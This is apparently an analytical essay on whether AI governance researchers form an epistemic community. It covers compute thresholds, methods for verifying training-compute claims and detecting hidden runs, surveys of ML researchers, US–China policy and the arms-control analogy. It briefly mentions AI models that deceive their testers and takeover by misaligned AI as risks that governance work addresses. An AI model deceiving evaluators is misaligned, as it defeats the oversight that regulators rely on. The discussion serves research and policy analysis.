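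His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses among them for expertise and balance. The chosen experts meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument instead of voting. When they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, and can record dissent.

Bommasani expects two objections: that AI researchers disagree too much, and that policy is not NeurIPS's business. His reply to the first is that a consensus need not cover everything and that a good process would make room for disagreement. A third objection is that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry. He thinks the conference could handle this in much the same way as it handles reviewers' conflicts of interest. But a reviewer with a conflict can hand the paper to someone else, while a panel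 that excluded everyone from industry would lose much of its expertise on the largest models.

In the dispute over thresholds, such a panel could quickly have agreed that training compute is a crude proxy for risk, since both sides had already written as much, and it could have said so with more authority than any of the participants. That agreement would not have settled whether the proxy is good enough to decide who files a report. The answer depends on how much a report costs, how many reports the regulator can read, and what happens to the models the proxy misses.

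Only one of the IPCC's three working groups covers the physical science of climate, while the other two study the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. If NeurIPS copied this arrangement, it would need economists, lawyers and political scientists for its equivalents of those two groups. Bommasani himself lists *Frontier AI Regulation*, which has a mixture of authors, among the papers that have begun to build consensus.

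### Broker, advocate or original researcher?

Governance researchers had all three roles in the history of compute thresholds, sometimes in a single paper, so their claims are easier to classify than the researchers themselves.

Heim and Koessler are passing on a technical finding when they explain that loss falls as training compute rises. The finding comes from machine learning researchers, and if those researchers retracted it, Heim and Koessler would have to retract it too. The same is true of the cautions they pass on, such as the poor record of predicting a model's individual abilities.

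Governance researchers produce their own findings when they argue that compute suits a first filter better than the alternatives. They compare it with risk estimates, capability tests and user numbers, looking at how well each tracks danger, how much it costs to measure and when a regulator could know it. One of the facts they need comes from scaling research, and the rest come from studying how regulation works. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2024)* is a similar analysis on a larger scale. It argues that compute has properties that no other input to AI shares, and warns that controlling it could concentrate too much power.

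Some of this research contains hardly any computer science. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains how Congress could put a basic definition in a statute and let an agency issue and update a more detailed one. This device from administrative law addresses much of Hooker's complaint about fixed numbers. Heim also contributed to this legal work, co-authoring *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) with Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues.

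Governance researchers become advocates when they press for a particular choice. Anderljung and colleagues did so by calling for government intervention, though they were tentative about the details. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece in Transformer, is plainer advocacy, arguing that regulators should keep using compute to identify the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler are close to Pielke's honest broker when they set out the alternatives, but less so when they recommend one. They recommend it openly and give their reasons, so this is not the stealth advocacy that Pielke objects to.

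On thresholds, then, governance researchers mostly advised governments on how to build a rule on a technical finding, and passing on the finding itself was a smaller part of their work. The finding fits in a sentence, and officials could have learned it from a machine learning researcher by phone. This balance may be unusual. A regulator who wants to know whether a company's tests can detect a deceptive model needs much more technical knowledge, and a governance researcher who cannot run such tests will have to rely on people who can.

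## Has technical AI governance joined the two groups or created a third?

Some technical researchers mainly build tools and run studies to help governments and other outsiders oversee AI, a field they call technical AI governance. They might design a test that a regulator can rely on, or a way to find out what a company has used its chips for. This work takes much the same skills as technical safety research but serves the aims of governance research, so the field could link the two groups.

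### What the field covers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can identify problems that need attention, for example by tracking how realistic AI-generated video has become. It can also help officials compare policies, and it can make new policies possible. For example, a law that requires outside audits is of little use until auditors have reliable ways to test a model.

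Reuel and colleagues' definition of technical AI governance leaves out work that aims directly to make AI systems safer. Under this definition, training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is safety research, while finding a way for a regulator to confirm that the model still refuses after release is technical governance. They admit that the distinction is less clear in computer security, since protecting a model from theft serves both purposes.

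They sort the open problems by capacity (what someone overseeing AI needs to be able to do) and by target (the part of AI development it applies to). The table gives an example of each combination:

| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find harmful material in huge datasets | Tell AI training from other uses of chips | Make evaluations reliable | Measure effects on users and society |
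| Access | Let outsiders study data without breaching privacy | Give academics computing power | Let auditors examine a model's internals | Share records of how people use a system |
| Verification | Confirm which data a developer used | Confirm where chips are and what they ran | Confirm a model's claimed properties | Confirm that the audited model is the one in use |
| Security | Stop users from extracting training data | Make chips resist tampering | Prevent theft of models | Detect attacks on a system |

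Two more capacities apply to all four targets. One is operationalisation, or turning legal and ethical aims into technical standards. The other is monitoring the whole AI industry, including its supply chains and environmental costs.

Reuel and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for academic papers on technical AI governance and found none. They then looked for gaps between what regulations require and what existing methods can do, and drew up a list of problems. Five experts criticised the first version, and the team added the targets to the grid after their comments. The team then held interviews and focus groups with more than 30 researchers and practitioners. The paper's 33 authors took part in these sessions, so most of the people consulted were presumably authors. The grid therefore records what this group considers important, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that there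 is no independent standard to test it against.

### How could an outsider check a claim about training compute?

A developer might say that it trained its largest model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1. A regulator in the developer's own country could demand its records and prosecute it for lying. A foreign government usually can't, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for methods that would work even against a state determined to cheat. They divide the problem into checking the computing that a developer declares and making sure that it isn't hiding more.

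One way to check a declared run is to repeat parts of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model, along with a record of how the training was done. It gives the verifier a hash of each snapshot, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot later.
2. The verifier picks some of the intervals between snapshots at random.
3. A computing cluster that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals.
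4. If each result matches the developer's next snapshot, the record for that interval is probably honest.

The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole run. If the developer misreported 20 of 100 intervals, repeating ten chosen at random from the 100 would expose at least one false record about 90 per cent of the time.

This is hard because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. If the verifier accepts approximate matches, a cheat can exploit the leeway. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a prize-winning paper in which Naci Cankaya showed that most of the apparent randomness comes from how a developer sets up its hardware and software. A verifier who knows the setup can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware. But Cankaya showed this for inference (running a finished model), and training is a separate problem.

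Researchers have also found ways to fake a training record with few resources. Reuel and colleagues describe a defence that its inventors tested against single attacks but not several at once. The defence also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, code and model, which a company or a rival state would be reluctant to do.

Another option is to use chips with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about which program ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers Nvidia's version on its H100 chip the most relevant because the protected area is on the AI chip itself, but says the technology still needs research before governments could rely on it.

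Even if the declared run is genuine, the developer may have done another in secret. Suppose it has 100,000 Nvidia A100 chips and the declared run took ten weeks. At full speed, the chips could have done 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so the declared run accounts for only a fifth of their capacity. The rest would be enough for a secret run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

The developer therefore has to account for its other chips too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the hardware issue a receipt for each job, so that a verifier can add up the receipts and compare the total with the data centre's capacity. In this example, the developer can leave no more than about 5 per cent of the capacity unexplained if the verifier is to rule out a secret run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But chips rarely reach full speed in training, and if half speed were the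 best anyone could manage, 10 per cent could safely go unexplained. Someone who knows machine learning has to estimate that limit, and Baker and colleagues list this among the open problems.

Several teams have proposed ways to make the accounting easier. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari of MIRI built software that recognises training from a chip's power and memory use, without reading what is on the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), by Cankaya and four co-authors, proposes devices that record hashes of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests dividing chips into small groups and keeping the connections between groups too slow for training a large model across them.

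None of this helps if the verifier doesn't know where the chips are. In another MIRI paper, Rahman calculates that a developer could exceed 10²⁶ operations with less than $4 billion of hardware spread over many sites, each too small to trigger monitoring. One remedy is to track the chips by timing how long each takes to answer a trusted server. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

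### Where lawyers and diplomats come in

Other ways of finding hidden computing depend on people. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think whistleblower programmes could start now, whereas a cheat could probably get around the hardware methods until much more research is done. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with a ban on certain research, including search warrants. Engineers' expertise doesn't cover who should issue an international search warrant, or how to protect an employee who reports her own government.

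Verification also needs a political decision about how much doubt to accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but governments, not seismologists, chose the two numbers, each judging how much uncertainty it could accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

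The article describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, and warns that progress on one problem may make another worse. Better analysis of a data centre's records would expose more cheating but also reveal more secrets to the other side. A country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to sign, however good the monitoring.

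| Task | Technical work | Legal or diplomatic work | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the declared run | Make training repeatable and fake records detectable | Agree who controls the trusted cluster | Exact repetition works for inference |
| Account for other known chips | Secure the chips and monitoring devices | Gain the right to install devices and protect trade secrets | Early software and designs |
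| Find hidden chips | Build trackers that are hard to fool | Pass tracking and whistleblower laws, share intelligence | A US tracking bill has passed a House committee |
| Decide whether the evidence is good enough | Estimate what a cheat could still hide | Settle how much doubt to accept and how to respond | No US–Chinese agreement to verify |

The tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, has a companion version in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Diplomacy is at an earlier stage. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), American and Chinese officials planned to discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI at a November summit, but a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working.

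### Workshops, posts and familiar names

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held its first workshop on technical AI governance in Vancouver in July 2025 and a second in Seoul a year later. The page for the first workshop's social event, TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025*, lists 225 attendees. In ICML's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, the organisers say that the field still lacks "a consistent, dedicated venue".

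Other meetings include policymakers. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) describes a conference that FAR.AI, the safety research group, held in Washington in March with RAND and two other think tanks. More than 200 people came, compared with more than 150 the year before. Congressman Bill Foster discussed the Chip Security Act. In a talk on evaluations, Reuel showed that a system with a reported accuracy of 90 per cent might really score anywhere from 72 to 100 per cent.

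Some employers now have specialist teams. MIRI, long known for alignment theory, has a Technical Governance Team that had six papers at the Seoul workshop. Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and an Oxford laboratory specialises in hardware for AI governance. Newcomers can train through MATS or through ERA's fellowship track in technical governance. Nobody seems to have counted the jobs, so it is hard to tell whether the field offers many people a career.

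Many of the same people work on the field's papers and workshops. Four of the taxonomy's authors (Reuel, Bucknall, Lisa Soder and Robert Trager) were among the eight organisers of the Vancouver workshop, and Soder also organised the one in Seoul. Mauricio Baker and Lennart Heim worked on both the taxonomy and the 2025 report on verification. Heim also wrote a paper for the Vancouver workshop with Rahman, who had two papers at the Seoul workshop.

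But the field is larger than this circle. The programme in ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* lists authors for 27 contributions, and only four have an author who had worked on the taxonomy. Many of the others study topics such as privacy or watermarking, and their authors may think of themselves mainly as computer scientists who happened to have a suitable paper.

### Who wrote the taxonomy?

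The taxonomy's author list gives some idea of where these people come from. The table uses the first affiliation given for each author:

| Type of employer | Authors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their research centres | 19 | Reuel (Stanford), Bucknall and Trager (Oxford), Stephen Casper (MIT) |
| Governance institutes and think tanks | 8 | Ben Garfinkel, Heim, Markus Anderljung and Alan Chan (GovAI), Soder (interface) |
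| AI companies and their research labs | 3 | Sara Hooker (Cohere For AI), Irene Solaiman (Hugging Face) |
| Small technical research groups | 2 | Jeffrey Ladish (Palisade Research) |
| None | 1 | Baker |

By a rough count, two-thirds of the paper's 33 authors trained in computer science, engineering or a related subject. Some of them, including Chan and Heim, were already working at a governance institute. Only a few authors are political scientists or lawyers. Garfinkel and Trager are the most prominent of these, and Trager is the last author, a position that often goes to a senior researcher. The author list is also weak evidence of agreement, because the paper states that most of its authors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

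The paper's intended readers are more uniform. Its guide suggests sections for people in seven fields, all technical, from cryptography to hardware engineering. This makes sense for a paper that aims to recruit technical researchers, but a lawyer who wanted to help would have to work out where to start.

More recent work on verification is at least as technical. *Fingerprinting* has five authors, who list MATS, the Oxford hardware laboratory, the nonprofit SaferAI, the company Martian and RWTH Aachen University as affiliations; one describes themselves as independent. None lists a law school or a politics department. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* describes a May 2026 meeting for people in machine learning, cryptography, systems and hardware security.

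### Does a technical focus crowd out questions of power?

Some scholars object that treating AI governance as a technical problem hides questions about who should rule and with whose consent. *The Last Vote* (2025) argues that purely technical approaches miss what AI does to democratic institutions. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that the debate should move from audits and ethics to authority and law, and *Deciding how to respond* (2025) recommends that policymakers rely more on public reasoning and less on technical methods. All three criticize AI policy in general rather than work on chips or training records.

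Questions about legitimacy and power still apply to technical AI governance. A government could use a perfect method for counting operations to detect that a company had crossed a threshold, but citizens could not use it to learn who had chosen the threshold, whether the choice was fair or how to challenge it. The method could also give whoever ran the system a new kind of power, because they could watch every large data centre.

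Reuel and colleagues anticipated much of this. They warn against relying on technical fixes for social problems, and say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. They also acknowledge that tools for monitoring chips could be used for surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting that danger with a system that would cover only users of thousands of AI chips over several months and would require several parties to approve any enforcement.

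This is a good reply to the charge that technical researchers ignore power, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about crowding out, which is about money and attention. The taxonomy ends with a call for funders and governments to support more technical governance research, and a foundation that agrees may have less to spend on constitutional law. But politicians may not seriously consider a treaty until somebody shows that compliance can be checked, so technical work can also give lawyers and diplomats more to do. Evidence that legal and political research had lost funding to technical governance would strengthen the objection, but the critics cited here argue about ideas rather than budgets.

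The critics also borrow from the approach they criticise. *The Last Vote* makes democratic integrity "a primary optimization objective" and offers ways to measure it, which engineers could use more easily than most political philosophy.

### Have the two groups merged?

There are some signs of a merger. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was a partner in a technical safety conference in Oxford in May 2026, according to *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*. Some technical researchers have also come to think more like governance researchers. At the Washington conference, Casper pointed out that OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 very carefully in April 2022. Four months later Stable Diffusion came out without content filters, and within two days it was the main tool for making sexual images of people without their consent. He concluded that safety depends on the whole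 ecosystem and can't be achieved one model at a time.

Most people in either group can do their jobs without dealing with technical governance. An interpretability researcher doesn't need to know how to inspect a data centre, and a specialist in liability law doesn't need to know how to repeat a training run. The field is also too small to account for a merger of the two groups, if one is happening. The Vancouver workshop had about as many contributions as GovAI alone had publications that year.

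There is better evidence that a small group of specialists connects the two. Reuel and Bucknall helped to organise a workshop for machine learning researchers and later spoke to policymakers in Washington. Tim Fist, another of the taxonomy's authors, went further in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written with Khan and colleagues, by urging the United States to speed up work on verification so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. These specialists bring technical knowledge to policymakers and also tell technical researchers which problems governments need solved.

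Most of the specialists seem to have come from the technical side, and few legal or political scholars have joined them. Technical organisations often do the field's legal work themselves. Scher's paper on search warrants and whistleblowers, for example, came from MIRI and appeared at a machine learning conference. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI but leaves out those that discuss only the design of institutions, where a political scientist might well have started.

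There are exceptions. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a workshop in February 2026 on independent bodies that would check AI systems. The workshop opened with a talk by Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, followed by a panel on technical methods. Trager has also been involved from the start.

Technical AI governance is best described as a specialism within governance research that links the field to technical work. Most of its members come from the technical side, and it is much better connected to computer science than to law or diplomacy. This gap matters most at the last step in checking a training run, when a government has to decide how much doubt it can accept, because few of the people who design the checks have studied how governments make such decisions.

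## Do governance researchers meet the criteria of an epistemic community of their own?

Few lawyers and political scientists have joined the specialists who design ways to monitor AI chips. The lawyers and political scientists could still form their own community, with its own view of what makes AI dangerous and what governments should do about it. Scholars who apply Haas's idea of an epistemic community to AI have usually defined the community more broadly, and they disagree about whom it includes.

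### Three ways to draw the boundary

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, drew the widest boundary. It takes in researchers, engineers, graduate students, NGO workers and campaigners, and so covers both governance and technical researchers. Belfield reviewed what these people had achieved together between 2013 and 2019:

- Some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter about autonomous weapons. In 2018, 50 people pledged to boycott a South Korean university over its links with an arms company, and the university soon declared that it would not work on such weapons.
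- More than 8,000 people signed a letter calling for safe and beneficial AI after a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Members of the community also founded research centres and contributed to over 30 national and international AI strategies.
- About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department. Two months later Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

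To explain these successes, Belfield used five conditions from Cross's work on when epistemic communities persuade governments. The issue should be uncertain and prominent; the experts need access to decision makers; they need good data and aims that suit existing institutions; they should get involved early or in the technical stages of a decision; and they should be more credible and united than their rivals. Belfield judged that the AI community largely met all five, but expected its opportunities to shrink as the terms of debate settled and the subject became more political.

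These conditions help explain why a community succeeds, but a group could meet them without being a community. Belfield asserts that AI experts share causal beliefs and notions of validity but does not measure either. The Google case may not involve expert persuasion at all. Belfield also explains it by the bargaining power of Google's employees, who were hard to replace and could leave. A boundary that includes campaigners also includes people Haas would assign to a social movement.

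Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a narrower group, people who publish research on machine learning. They expected these researchers to help set norms for AI, as earlier epistemic communities had done for nuclear weapons and chlorofluorocarbons. In autumn 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered at least part of the survey.

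Among the machine learning researchers surveyed, 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have more priority, and 59 per cent supported reviewing potentially harmful work before publication. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Members of an epistemic community share a policy aim, and about a third of respondents did not want more priority for safety. In Haas's terms, machine learning researchers look more like economists, a profession that may contain an epistemic community, than like an epistemic community themselves.

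One result also separates the respondents from governance researchers. They rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of 13 issues, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Competition between the United States and China came last, with an average of 1.77, compared with 2.52 among the American public. Dafoe, one of the survey's six authors, had made rivalry between great powers a main theme of his governance agenda the year before. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the question's wording had lowered the score, because someone could believe the danger is real but doubt that careful management would reduce it. Few of the respondents can have been safety specialists, so the gap may be between people who study AI risk and people who don't.

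Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe one "AI safety epistemic community" that formed when several overlapping groups merged. These groups took their ideas from effective altruism, existential risk research and longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues examined four ways the community recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The typical recruit they describe is a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums and later builds language models at a company. Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), in announcing a talk by Ahmed, adds that members' presence in industry, academia and policy organisations ensures that they will continue to influence debates about AI.

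This account fits the evidence on fellowships and donors well, since many governance and technical researchers passed through the same programmes. But Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, which is less than Haas requires. People could meet this definition and still disagree about what causes the danger or whether to halt AI development. Ahmed and colleagues also began with places where people who worry about existential risk gather, so their study would miss a CSET analyst who came from defence intelligence and never read the forums, even if she wrote a lot about AI.

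### Shared values and causal beliefs

Nearly everyone in AI governance wants AI to be safe, but *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) shows that this agreement may mean little. In its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the White House treated safety as a matter of audits, careful use of data and protection from harms such as discrimination. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, focused mainly on mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could meet one standard but not the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough that groups with different aims can cooperate on it.

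People can support the same AI policy without sharing the same values. Biden's executive order covered civil rights, lost jobs, biological weapons and foreign actors who train models, so a biosecurity analyst and a civil rights lawyer could both support it while disagreeing about which harms matter most. The policy experts on the LEAP forecasting panel came from places as different as GovAI, RAND and AI Now, and being called policy experts doesn't guarantee that they share values. People who trained at GovAI or ERA probably have many more values in common, but alignment researchers who went through similar programmes share those values too.

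Haas's behavioural test for shared causal beliefs is whether members of the community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined those beliefs. If somebody proved that AI systems are easy to align, a governance researcher who worries mainly about a takeover by misaligned AI would have much less to do, but one who worries about permanent dictatorship would have more, because an aligned system would obey the dictator. By contrast, if chlorofluorocarbons had turned out to be harmless, nobody would have had a reason to control them to protect the ozone layer.

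Governance researchers may fail this test as a group even if they are willing to change their minds. Dafoe listed four routes to catastrophe, and a field that studies all four has no single causal belief that everyone's work depends on. The closest is the belief that competition encourages developers and states to take risks, which alignment researchers also hold.

### Shared tests of validity

A lawyer, a historian and an economist at the same think tank have no common procedure for deciding whether a claim is sound, because each uses the standards of their own discipline. Technical researchers look more unified from the outside because most of them run experiments on models, but they also disagree about standards.

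Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment researchers need stricter standards than other AI researchers. Ordinary machine learning researchers show what a system can do and report its average performance, but alignment researchers have to show what a system will not do, even when somebody provokes it or it is trying to deceive the tester. If a system passes 99.9 per cent of tests, the failures are therefore more informative than the successes. Navaie wants the evidence for a safety claim to be stronger the worse and less reversible a failure would be, but doesn't propose a numerical target. Aircraft designers have one, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but nobody has the accident records to support a similar number for AI.

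In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed the limits of their results and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system. This is weak evidence about how often such outside checks happen. Navaie coded all the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing these checks could be as high as 28 per cent. New papers are also published before others have had time to replicate them. Navaie plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder, which should reduce the problems of small sample size and reliance on one coder.

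Governance researchers face much the same question about the burden of proof. Should a company have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, or should a regulator have to show that it is dangerous? The disagreement over this question doesn't divide governance researchers from technical ones. An alignment researcher and a lawyer who both put the burden on the company may agree about more than two lawyers who disagree about where it belongs.

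### Outcompeting China or agreeing limits with it

Governance researchers disagree most sharply about China. Dean Ball came from a think tank to help write the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan presents AI as a contest for global dominance that the United States has to win. Leonard Dung and his co-author argue against such a race, and MIRI's Scher has studied how to verify a ban on certain AI research.

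The Action Plan is a government document, so it reflects what the president wanted as well as what its drafters thought. But some researchers outside government also want the United States to stay ahead, and can give a safety reason for it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead allows more caution, because the leader chooses a level of precautions s = D/e, up to a maximum of 1, where D is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams.

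Suppose that export controls increase the American lead from 0.3 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues did not apply their model to export controls, but the sums are easy:

| | Leader's precautions | Risk if full precautions always work | Risk if they work half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls: lead 0.3, enmity 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 70% |
| Lead rises to 0.5, enmity stays at 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
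| Lead rises to 0.5, enmity rises to 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |

The controls make everyone safer if China doesn't mind them much. If they double the enmity, they make things worse, even though the United States is further ahead. The break-even point is an enmity of about 0.83, where 0.5/e is again 0.6. Wang argues similarly, without the mathematics, that tension with China may add as much risk as the controls remove, and that people who describe chip policy simply as a safety measure overlook this trade-off.

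A supporter of the controls and a supporter of a treaty could both accept this model and disagree only about how China will react. They would then be factions of one community, as Adler's arms controllers were. Someone who wants the United States to dominate for its own sake, and wouldn't give up any of its lead for caution, has a different aim and belongs with the community's rivals. It is often hard to tell from a policy recommendation which kind of person wrote it. The Action Plan, for example, recommends exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are, so that officials can keep them away from hostile countries. Treaty designers want the same technology so that each side can check on the other.

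### Company frameworks, binding law or a halt

Governance researchers also differ over whom to trust with safety. GovAI gives companies feedback on their own safety frameworks, which makes sense only if a company might follow a good one. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but wanted governments to set and enforce standards. Some of MIRI's researchers work on how to stop dangerous AI development altogether.

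The difference between company safety frameworks and law has shrunk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU's code of practice, which GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped draft, also calls for one. Someone who spent 2023 improving voluntary frameworks may therefore have helped shape later rules. A critic could reply that companies got to write the first draft of their own regulation. Both could be true, and the criticism will be stronger if regulators seldom reject what companies write.

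Supporters of a halt are further from everyone else, because they doubt that any framework would be enough. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, a company can keep every promise in its framework and still cause a disaster, even if a law makes those promises binding. Wei Dai found this doubt missing from governance drafts in 2019. Whether the doubt is justified is largely a technical question, so governance researchers can't settle it among themselves, and technical researchers haven't settled it either.

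Some people accept the doubt and still work on frameworks because they think a halt is politically impossible. They may share MIRI's final aim and differ only on tactics. But the common policy aim Haas describes is something experts can bring to a minister, and "regulate the companies" would be very different advice from "stop the companies."

### The four elements, one by one

| Element | Do governance researchers share it? | Do both groups together share it? | Main evidence |
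|---|---|---|---|
| Values | In part | In part | People from fellowships such as GovAI's and MATS share a concern with extreme risks; others start from national security, civil rights or corporate power |
| Causal beliefs | In part | In part | Many in both groups think competition weakens precautions; they disagree about whether safe AI is affordable and whether an American lead helps |
| Tests of validity | No common test | No common test, but each group uses the other's findings | Lawyers, historians and experimenters have separate standards; Heim and Koessler rely on machine learning research about scaling |
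| Policy aim | In general terms only | In general terms only | Experts widely support testing and outside audits; they are divided over China and a halt |

If governance researchers formed a separate epistemic community, they should agree with each other clearly more than they agree with technical researchers. But the two columns of verdicts are nearly the same. Governance researchers alone are hardly more united than the two groups combined, because they are themselves divided on the main disputes, over China and a halt to AI development.

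No survey has asked a good sample of governance researchers about all four elements, so these verdicts rest on their writings and on studies designed for other purposes. Published texts probably exaggerate disagreement, because a report that says what everyone already thinks is less likely to be noticed. Surveys that ask about audits in the abstract understate it. The verdict on tests of validity is the most reliable, because it depends on how people in different disciplines work rather than on their current beliefs.

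A smaller group, the people who entered either field through the same fellowships and forums, would meet the criteria better than governance researchers as a whole. As Ahmed and colleagues argue, they share values and many causal beliefs. They mainly lack a shared policy aim, since supporters and opponents of a halt come from the same programmes.

### How strategists and physicists became one community

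Nuclear arms control shows that experts with very different training can agree closely enough to influence a treaty. The American community that Adler describes in *The emergence of cooperation* included Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician and logician at RAND who wrote influential reports on how vulnerable American bombers and missiles were to attack. It also included physicists and engineers, among them Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer who was President Kennedy's science adviser.

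They agreed on a surprising causal belief, that each superpower is safer when the other can always strike back. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose the United States could destroy most Soviet missiles in a surprise attack and shoot down the rest as they arrived.
2. In a crisis, Soviet leaders would fear losing their weapons before they could use them, so they might fire first.
3. A shield over American cities would therefore make a Soviet attack more likely.
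4. Both countries would be safer if neither built such a shield.

Most senior American officers thought these theories odd, since they seemed to imply that the country should not aim at Soviet missiles and perhaps should not defend its own cities. But the argument gave people from different disciplines something definite to work on. Physicists could calculate whether a defence would stop enough missiles, and strategists could work out how the other side would respond. Wiesner had directed the staff of a government study of the problem in the 1950s, which convinced him that no defence could really protect Americans in an all-out nuclear war.

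It also helped that many of the scientists had worked in the same wartime laboratories or attended the same summer studies for the military. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. An enlarged edition followed early the next year, and when its 20,000 copies sold out, the publisher printed more, which was unheard of for such a specialised work. Some members took government posts where they could apply the ideas themselves.

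The arms control community had rivals on both sides. Some strategists believed that a country could fight and win a nuclear war. Campaigners for disarmament wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, and thought that making them more stable was too modest a goal. Adler records that many scientists who leaned towards disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. Their support allowed the community to grow.

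Soviet experts heard the argument directly from American scientists at the Pugwash conferences, at the Dartmouth conferences from 1959, and in a disarmament study group that met for ten years from 1965. At first it seemed to have no effect. RAND analysts reported in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners were not interested in this technical approach to arms control, and in 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what looked like a missile defence system of its own. Opinion in Moscow gradually changed, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

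Adler treats the idea as one cause among several. Soviet leaders also feared the American lead in technology, wanted recognition as equals and hoped to save money. The idea could affect a treaty only after the American government chose it as a basis for negotiation.

### Does AI have an equivalent?

AI researchers have formed many of the same social ties as nuclear scientists. MATS, ERA and GovAI connect them in roughly the way that wartime laboratories and summer studies connected nuclear scientists. Documents such as the Singapore Consensus, whose steering committee includes several members from China, are their counterpart to the Pugwash conferences. Some AI safety researchers also depend on a sponsor with a large stake in their conclusions, as many nuclear strategists did. The US Air Force, for example, paid for most of RAND's early work.

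AI governance researchers do not agree on which policy follows from their diagnosis. The belief that competition makes developers careless resembles nuclear strategists' belief that vulnerable missiles make leaders too ready to launch, because both concern how one side's choices affect the other's incentives. But the nuclear argument led to a particular measure, a limit on missile defences, whereas people who accept the argument about competition have recommended export controls, a treaty, licensing and a halt.

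Time may explain the difference. Arms control theory took shape between 1958 and 1960, about 13 years after the first nuclear weapons, and the treaty followed in 1972. Dafoe published his agenda for AI governance only in 2018. In 2020 Belfield noted that some scholars doubted whether experts on military AI were united enough to play the role that nuclear experts had played before 1972. Belfield was more hopeful, partly because the campaign against autonomous weapons seemed to have made about as much progress as the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had at a similar age.

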